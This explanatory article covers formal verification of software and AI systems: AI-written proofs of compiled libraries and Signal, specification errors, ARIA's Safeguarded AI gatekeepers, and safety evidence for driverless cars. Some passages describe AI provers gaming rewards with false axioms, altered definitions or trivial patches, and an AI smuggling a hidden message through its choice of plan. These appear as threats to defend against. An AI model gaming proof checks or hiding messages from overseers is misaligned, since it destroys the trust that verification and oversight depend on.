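2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, whatever the operating system returns and wherever the data sits in memory, within the limits of those descriptions.
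3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

The proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and crashes when the output differs from the original input, a proof that it never crashes also proves that compression loses no data.

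Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to 239 harnesses, and Claude found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for its format, which is a much stronger property.

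A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, which would take a person a year and a half of full-time work to read at 200 lines an hour. Nobody has to read the proof, but people do have to rely on its trusted base. Lim and colleagues divide this base into three parts: the harness and theorem statement, the descriptions of the processor and operating system, and the Rocq checker with the compiler and computer it runs on.

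### Why the proofs concern compiled code

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. A proof about the source code holds for the running program only if the compiler is correct. Proving properties of the machine code directly avoids having to trust the compiler. This approach also works for programs in any language, and machine instructions are simpler to describe formally than a language like C.

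The theorem applies only to one compiled program on one kind of processor, RISC-V, whose simple instruction set makes proofs easier. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. The proofs do not carry over to these other versions in the same way as the patches, which are useful everywhere because a bug in the source code will usually affect all versions.

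In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes two versions of a standard routine for comparing two pieces of text. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The team, at the security company Zellic and its partner V12, began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. The theorem assumes one particular model of processor and no outside interference with the program, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

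OSS-Verify covers only programs that are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and contain all the library code they use. Most server software does many things at once, and the theorems don't cover bugs in which threads interfere with each other. Producing the proofs also takes so many tokens that lowering the cost is one of the project's next tasks.

The software that a verified program depends on can also contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The proof covered zlib but assumed the runtime was correct.

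### One path through a library

OSS-Verify's most serious weakness is that it relies on harnesses developers wrote to find bugs quickly. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order. The theorem covers every input to that sequence of calls, but not the different ways other programs will call the library.

Lim and colleagues demonstrate this with their file reader, which contains the min(n, c) mistake. Its harness opens a file, reads once, and closes it. On a first read p is 0, so limiting the request to c is correct, and a prover can show that the harness never crashes, whatever the input. But a program might open a 64-byte file and request 40 bytes twice. After the first read p is 40. The second request is for fewer than 64 bytes, so the library allows it and copies bytes 41 to 80. The last 16 come from whatever lies next in memory, which could be part of someone's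 password.

To see how common the gap is, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries for which Anthropic and Theorem have released proofs. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions the library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib, 6.5% for cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, and zero for two libraries. These percentages understate how much code the proofs reach, since a single call to a function that reads a file may run a large part of the library. But even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

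Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with one that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes", "read 40 bytes", "close". The new harness skips any instruction that breaks the library's rules, for example a read before the file is open. Every legal sequence of calls then corresponds to some input, so a theorem about all inputs covers every program that uses the library properly. They used AI agents to extract the rules from code and documentation and to write the harnesses, and reviewed the results by hand. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them exposed new bugs.

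The corresponding theorems are harder to prove because a prover has to find a statement that stays true after every possible call, as p ≤ c does for the file reader, rather than follow a fixed sequence of calls. In a real library, that statement may have to describe thousands of linked objects in memory. Lim and colleagues released the harnesses as challenges for others.

### Proving that messages stay secret

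A messaging app that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026 Google DeepMind took on the more ambitious task of verifying the security of Signal, an encrypted messenger. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They say the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million.

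No existing test could define "secure", so human experts decided what the agents had to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the project took four weeks, that people had to review only about 1% of the code, and that Signal's staff commented on the method.

DeepMind also tested the specification by taking a copy of the code and restoring two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. If the specification had been so weak that almost any program met it, the faulty versions would probably have met it too. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test shows little about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

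This proof also concerns a test program. It covers sessions and messages between two people, and leaves out the rest of Signal's library.

| | seL4 | OSS-Verify | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Operating-system kernel | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | Test program from Signal's library |
| Property | Code does exactly what its specification describes | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Core cryptographic protections in one-to-one messaging |
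| Origin of the specification | Experts | Generated from developers' fuzz tests | Experts |
| Author of the proof | Experts | Claude | Gemini-based agents |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 600,000 per program | Over 3 million, or about 6.5 million |

All three projects count as formal verification. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A buyer who saw only that label could not tell whether it guaranteed secrecy or freedom from crashes.

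### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem states the intended property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when an AI writes the proof as well as the definitions and theorem, mistakes in the definitions or theorem can go unnoticed if nobody reviews either. They work for Runtime Verification, a commercial verification company, but also cite results from other groups.

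One group asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of a well-known paper on the method etcd uses. The model passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across frontier models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

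This objection is serious for projects in which an AI reads a program and writes its own description of it. It has less force against OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code, which work on the compiled program itself. Their descriptions of the processor could still be wrong, but each one can be used for many programs, so it is worth checking carefully. For projects that need a separate model of the program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

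The theorem may also be weaker than it looks. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI system to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The system wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

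A safety property can also be true only because its assumptions never hold. "If two sessions share a login token, the database blocks both" is true of any program in which sessions cannot share a token, even one that blocks nothing. A simple precaution is to require a proof that the assumptions can hold, such as an example in which they do. This catches impossible assumptions, but not those that hold only in trivial cases.

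Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from CE Labs, and said two of them were in the mathematical specification. CE Labs had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two companies were publicly quarrelling by then, and part of their disagreement may be over whether a specification counts as verified code, though the bugs would expose the library's users either way.

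### Authors who look for loopholes

The mathematicians and programmers who first used proof assistants made honest mistakes, but an AI model trained with rewards for finished proofs may learn any trick that gets a proof accepted.

An AI could get a misleading proof accepted by adding an axiom. If a file includes the axiom that 0 = 1, every theorem follows, and the kernel will accept the proof because the logic is valid. The AI could also change a definition so that a familiar-looking theorem means something else. Software can detect both tricks fairly easily. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main public library of mathematics.

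In OSS-Verify, Claude can change the program that the theorem is about, although it does not write the theorem. A patch that made a library return immediately, whatever the input, would make the proof trivial and the library useless. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. The audits matter most because a penalty discourages cheating without preventing it.

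A bug in the kernel itself could still let a false theorem through. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker that is small and itself verified. Lean also has several independent kernels, and according to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between them expose bugs that no single one would catch. A model could get a false theorem past all of them only through a flaw that they share. Most neural-network verifiers do not allow this kind of second check.

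### What people still have to read

Computer scientists in the 1970s objected to program proofs on the grounds that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues study, discuss and reuse its proof, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for that. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to the debate now that AI agents write programs that people do not fully understand. Proofs have become longer and duller since the 1970s, but a proof assistant's kernel can check them, so people can spend their time on the theorem statement, which is usually far shorter.

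*Counting by the Book* (2026), a study that verifies vote counting in Alaska's ranked-choice elections, is an example of this division of work. The researchers used AI models to help write the proofs and some of the statements, but they wrote or personally reviewed every major definition and theorem statement. They also consulted court decisions on how to interpret the election law, since no kernel can check whether a formula matches what a statute means.

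The statement is sometimes too long to review. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness for all of a library's functions would be too large to review properly, and Lim and colleagues thought an unreviewed harness might not be a trustworthy specification. An AI could probably write one anyway, and another AI could review it, but people would then have to trust an AI's work, which is the problem the kernel had solved. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written.

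### Proofs around an AI agent

AI agents act through ordinary software, which has bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalise the toolkit developers use to build agents on Claude. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. A program between the agent and the bank allows payments only to approved accounts, up to £5,000 a day. If the agent has already spent *s* today and asks to pay *a*, the program must check that *a* ≤ 5,000 − *s*. If it compared *a* with the full £5,000, it would repeat the file reader's mistake, and a test with one payment a day would never reveal it. Trying to prove that the limit holds for every sequence of requests would expose it. Once the program is correct, the limit holds however the model behaves, as with the hospital's access rule, and the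 company can lose at most £5,000 a day through this route.

The proof does not help the agent decide which bills to pay. The agent might pay a forged invoice that appears to come from an approved supplier, or pay a real one twice, and the theorem would still hold in either case. Nobody knows how to write "this invoice is genuine" as a property of the digits in a payment request, and the language model that makes the decision is far too large for the methods that verified the collision-avoidance networks. The company can reduce the possible loss by lowering the limit, but then the agent can pay fewer of the company's real bills.

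Agents also write software. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This works even if nobody trusts the AI, provided the specification is complete, because the kernel's check does not depend on the AI's intentions. It can be dangerous if the specification is weak. A program that secretly copies customer records to another server need not crash, so it could have a valid proof of the property that OSS-Verify establishes. To rule that out, the specification has to state where the program may send data.

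## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and proofs about the physical world

A proof about software can show where a program sends data. To prove that an AI system running an electricity grid will not black out a city, engineers also need a mathematical description of the power lines, the weather and the customers. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to make such proofs practical. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

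In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, asked for a guarantee that limits the chance of an unsafe outcome from every starting condition in a possibly infinite set.

### Environment model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative guarantee based on an environment model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier may show that the system always meets the specification within the model, or that it does so with at least a stated probability.

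Engineers can build each component more or less rigorously, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
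| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The AI-written software proofs are at level 9, since they are sound but far too long to read. The top levels of the other two scales, for specifications and world models, are mostly ideals, because nobody could write down everything people might want and few useful properties hold in every possible world. A realistic system would combine a strong verifier with hand-written rules and an audited world model, and it could model its own sensors more strictly than it models the people around it.

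Dalrymple's thesis includes a sample specification. In words, it is:

*The probability that the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing is less than one in 10,000.*

To check this, a verifier needs a definition of harm and a model that can predict what happens both when the AI acts and when it does nothing.

### How a gatekeeper works

A gatekeeper is a system that lets an AI act only with a valid certificate. Dalrymple's version has four steps:

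1. AI models help human experts write the environment model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. A training process produces a controller for the task, such as balancing a grid, and an AI searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
3. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate.
4. If the certificate is valid, the operators may deploy the controller. If not, any counterexamples go back into training.

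As with the software proofs, nobody has to trust the AI that finds the certificate. A gatekeeper can also work while the system is running. Before each action, it checks that a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

A capable AI might still misuse its freedom to choose among safe plans. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, its choice can carry a hidden ten-bit message, perhaps to another AI. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the gatekeeper require a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. However, few practical problems have a single correct answer. Ammann also suggests the weaker option of capping how much information the choice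 can carry.

### A certificate for a random walk

One of the many kinds of certificate Dalrymple lists is simple enough to explain in full. Suppose a robot starts on a straight track that ends in a drop 10 metres to its right and continues indefinitely to its left. Every second the robot moves one metre, to the right with probability 0.25 and to the left with probability 0.75. Its position k starts at 0, and k = 10 is unsafe.

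The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every position and meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- V is at most ε at the start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all four hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who enters a fair casino with 1p and cannot borrow. However long the gambler plays, they will have at most 1p on average, so the chance of ever reaching £1 is at most 1%.

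Suppose the robot stops if it reaches an unsafe state, and let P be the probability that it reaches one within n steps. By the fourth condition, the expected value of V after n steps is still at most ε. The runs that ended in an unsafe state contribute at least P × 1 to that average, and the others contribute at least zero, so P ≤ ε. This is true for every n, so the bound holds however long the robot runs.

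A function that works here is V(k) = 3^(k−10). It is always positive, and V(10) = 1. A move to the right triples V and a move to the left divides it by three, so its expected value after one step is:

*0.25 × 3V + 0.75 × V/3 = 0.75V + 0.25V = V*

V therefore never rises in expectation. At the start V(0) = 3⁻¹⁰, or 1/59,049, so the chance that the robot ever falls is at most about 1.7 in 100,000. Although someone had to devise the function, anyone can check it in a minute.

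Now suppose that the engineers measured the robot's movements on a dry floor, but the floor is wet. The robot slips, and the true probability of a move to the right is 0.4. The exact chance of ever reaching 10 is then (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, which is 1,024 times the certified limit.

The proof was valid, but the model it relied on was wrong. With the true probabilities, the expected value of V after one step is 0.4 × 3V + 0.6 × V/3 = 1.4V, so the fourth condition fails badly. The checker could not have caught the error because it used the engineers' figure of 0.25.

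### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that models of the physical world will always be wrong in ways like this, and usually in ways that are harder to fix. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved properties of the program, but not that the rover would land safely.

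One of Dickson's objections is that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating trillions of more complicated cells for years. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it and what they do with it, so it is unclear which part of society the modeller should include.

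Even with perfect rules, a prediction requires data about the starting conditions. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Dickson also doubts that outsiders could check such proofs against the physical world. A buyer can confirm that a proof about a DNA-synthesis machine is logically correct, but to know that the proof describes the machine in the buyer's laboratory, someone would have to keep inspecting the circuits for faults and hidden changes.

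Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected much less help with models and specifications. Software verification has since followed that pattern.

### Conservative models

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be vague and still be true. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can therefore use a deliberately broad model, as designers of verifiers often do.

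For the robot, this means assuming only that the probability of a move to the right is at most 0.4. The function V(k) = 1.5^(k−10) then meets all four conditions and limits the chance of a fall to about 1.7%. This limit holds whether the floor is wet, dry, or changing from one second to the next. It also holds for any starting point to the left of 0, so the engineers don't need to know exactly where the robot started. This answers much of Dickson's point about initial data.

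The resulting guarantee is weaker. On a dry floor, the new limit is 1,024 times too pessimistic. If the engineers cannot rule out a probability of 0.5, they can prove nothing useful, because a robot that is equally likely to move either way will eventually fall. One commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both correct and informative. The robot's model can be both if someone can justify the figure of 0.4. Whether anyone can justify the corresponding figures for a power grid depends on facts about grids, so neither side can settle it with a general argument.

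Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. A verifier would compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. Ammann concedes that this test would also block some useful gene therapies. The calculation is much smaller than Dickson's, but it still requires a reliable model of how two proteins interact. The test also covers only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroyed wheat would pass.

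Some good physical models have no proven limit on their errors. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified how far the springs' behaviour could differ from the rubber's.

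### Monitors and backups

The robot could check whether its model still fits by counting its moves to the right. The original model predicts about 25 in every 100 moves, and a wet floor produces about 40. A dry floor would produce at least 40 less than once in 1,000 times, so a count of 40 is good evidence that something has changed. But the robots that fall from a wet track take 50 moves on average, so an alarm that needs 100 moves would usually come too late.

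A backup controller deals with this better. Suppose a winch can always pull the robot back by one metre. The gatekeeper lets the robot move by itself only when it is at position 8 or lower. One move takes it to 9 at most, and from there the winch returns it to 8, so the robot never reaches 10. The engineers no longer need to know probabilities, but they do need to know that the winch works, that the robot never moves more than a metre at once, and that its position sensor is accurate. These facts are much easier to test than the behaviour of every possible floor.

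Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because a guarantee depends on its assumptions. If it assumes a dry floor, for example, there is good reason to monitor whether the floor is dry. The commenter who doubted conservative models thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection takes "guarantee" to mean certainty about the world, but the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, as Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply to Dickson.

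Some systems cannot be made safe just by switching off their controller. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that doing this to a self-driving car in traffic would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state.

### Narrow domains and real machines

Replying to Dickson, Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann argues that it suits areas that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as grids and supply chains. Dalrymple's thesis had set similar conditions for the first applications, which should be difficult because they have many components and should have an existing method to compare the AI against.

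This leaves a gap, because Ammann also intends the approach for AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who use them. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a conservative model of human psychology. The practical answer seems to be to let such a system produce only outputs that a verifier can check, so that no such model is needed. That would allow a schedule for power stations, for example, but not advice to a minister. The approach could then make a powerful AI safe for some valuable jobs, but it would not cover most of what people now use AI for.

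Ammann proposes matching a proof to a machine with tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a particular system. Privacy-preserving proofs could let outsiders check a certificate without seeing the design. Inspection would still be needed, since a machine with faulty wiring can carry a genuine signature, but inspectors could concentrate on the hardware that holds the keys.

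### What ARIA changed

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had a technical aim and a political one. The technical aim was to show, in at least one narrow area, that an AI system with a quantitative guarantee could beat existing methods on both performance and robustness. Full use of such a system in that area was meant to be worth billions of pounds.

The political aim was a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees. Dalrymple argued that rival developers might agree to this if the approach made the world safe enough for unrestricted AI within 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime. These figures came from a simplified game-theoretic model, and Dalrymple presented the agreement as the programme's most ambitious hope.

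The original plan included £18 million for one non-profit organisation to adapt frontier models to write environment models and search for proofs. ARIA cancelled this machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to produce now seemed likely to be developed without it, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

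Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, as ARIA (2026) reported. That May, Ammann's new thesis, which kept the title *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs. It also says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, starting with cybersecurity.

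One reason ARIA gave for the new target was that results come faster in software than in physical infrastructure. The change also avoids much of the difficulty that Dickson described, because a computer's behaviour follows written rules and an attacker on a network can only send it bits. An American military research programme called HACMS had already put formally verified software into vehicles, including a helicopter that carried people, and the software withstood professional attackers' attempts to break in.

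ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), excludes attacks that rely on deceived staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical signals that leak from a chip. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

The call offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify security software, and one "red team", which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. No organisation may serve on both sides. ARIA wants the attacks to expose gaps in the specifications, the lists of threats and the trusted base. The first teams were due to start in September 2026.

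### Results from the funded research

Much of the early money went to theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, whose joint task is to define languages for environment models, specifications and certificates. At least seven had closed by September 2026. When Ammann wrote the new thesis, a gatekeeper for a physical system was still a future goal. The thesis places work on grids and medical devices after work on cybersecurity.

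Some of the research addresses systems too large for the approach in the robot example. A grid has thousands of interacting parts, and nobody could guess a single function V for all of them. Ammann's thesis cites an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the funded projects, on combining Lyapunov functions through "assume-guarantee" reasoning. Lyapunov functions are close relatives of V that engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves that each part behaves well as long as its neighbours stay within certain limits, and then proves that the neighbours do stay within them. Another project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, works on certificates like V for properties that involve order in time, such as "after every fault, the power comes back".

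For systems where no person could write V, Ammann expects engineers to train a neural network to act as V. A verifier would then have to show that the network meets the four conditions in every state, which is the same kind of problem as proving properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The proof is therefore feasible for a controller with a few state variables, but much harder for a national grid.

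### Who decides how much risk to accept

A checker can confirm that the chance of harm is below one in 10,000, but people have to choose that number and the period it covers. A limit of one in 10,000 per day allows a harmful event about every 27 years, while the same limit per hour allows one about every 14 months.

The wording of a specification can also settle a moral question without anyone noticing. Dalrymple's sample specification counts harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Suppose an overloaded grid is about to black out a city, and the AI can prevent this by cutting power to a village that would otherwise have kept it, where someone depends on an electric ventilator. The AI would risk breaking the specification by preventing the blackout and would certainly meet it by doing nothing. Many people, though not all, would object to that result.

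In his thesis, Dalrymple proposed that groups of affected people should deliberate about acceptable risks and then decide whether each system could go ahead. In Ammann's thesis, the method is still an open problem, including how to make such choices legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect, especially when nobody knows exactly what those people want. ARIA has sought economists, lawyers and social scientists to work on this, and one idea is a bargaining formula that combines conflicting preferences. For the grid, the formula would have to set how many city households count for as much as one village household.

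## Driverless cars: formal rules, test miles and safety cases

ARIA's gatekeepers for physical machines are still only planned, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and people have had to decide that these cars are safe enough. A formal driving rule can show that a car will never cause certain kinds of crash, and crash counts over many miles can show that it crashes less often than human drivers do. A safety case is broader and is meant to show that no unreasonable risk remains, whatever its source.

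### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, and wanted verifiable minimum requirements for every self-driving car. One rule sets the gap a car must keep from the car ahead.

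The gap has to be long enough for a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and speeds up until it does. It then brakes fairly gently. To rule out a collision, the gap must be at least:

*d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)*

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car ahead, and t is the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

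- While responding, the car behind covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 m, to stop.
- The car ahead stops within 20²/16, or 25 m.

The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. That is two seconds of travel, the gap many driving instructors recommend. The car behind is never slower than the car ahead, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped, and they cannot collide before then. Most of the 40 m comes from the difference in braking. If the car behind also braked at 8 m/s², 13 m would be enough.

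*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had expressed RSS in equations of motion rather than logic, so nobody could formally derive what the rules implied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addressed part of this objection by writing the lengthwise rules of RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proving that cars obeying these rules do not collide. It also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors to measure how closely simulated cars matched the model.

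The proof assumes the speeds and the gap are known, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar and lasers. If its sensors overestimate the gap by 10%, a reading of 40 m means a true gap of less than 37 m, and in the worst case the car hits the one ahead at about 5 m/s. If the sensors miss a stationary lorry, the car has no speed or gap to put into the formula.

Other drivers can also break the assumptions. A car that runs into the back of a lorry stops far faster than its brakes could stop it. If it stopped instantly, a follower 40 m behind would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The follower would need a gap of 65 m to cover that case, and in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Engineers can make the model more conservative, as with the robot on the wet floor, but a car that allows for everything will hardly be able to merge. *Algorithmic Ethics* calls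 RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The values of b and B are also partly social choices.

In theory, there would be no accidents if every car followed RSS. While people still drive, RSS can at most keep a car from causing accidents, and a car that follows it perfectly can still be hit from behind.

### Miles without a death

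Counting crashes avoids the need to model other drivers, because real ones are on the road. Suppose deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with rate r would have had at least one with probability C:

*1 − e^(−rn) = C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/r*

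At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so this is the 3/n rule again. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, at that confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

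This result takes the fewest miles, since it assumes no deaths and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count k is about 1.96/√k. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies released them.

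### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has since driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, mostly as a commercial taxi service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

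| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. Waymo's statisticians calculate intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. The last column applies the same model to the counts and treats the human benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

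The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. It counts every crash in which something touched its car, whoever was at fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved. Federal rules require it to report these crashes, and it publishes the case numbers so that others can repeat the analysis.

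Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for this. The estimate is national and may not fit every city, but the reduction would still be about 74% without any correction, so underreporting cannot explain most of the difference. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than average. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

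The comparison is weaker evidence that Waymo drives as well as a good driver, because the benchmark includes people who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. The reduction for this type was 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. A following-distance rule would help only where the Waymo car hit the car ahead, and Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

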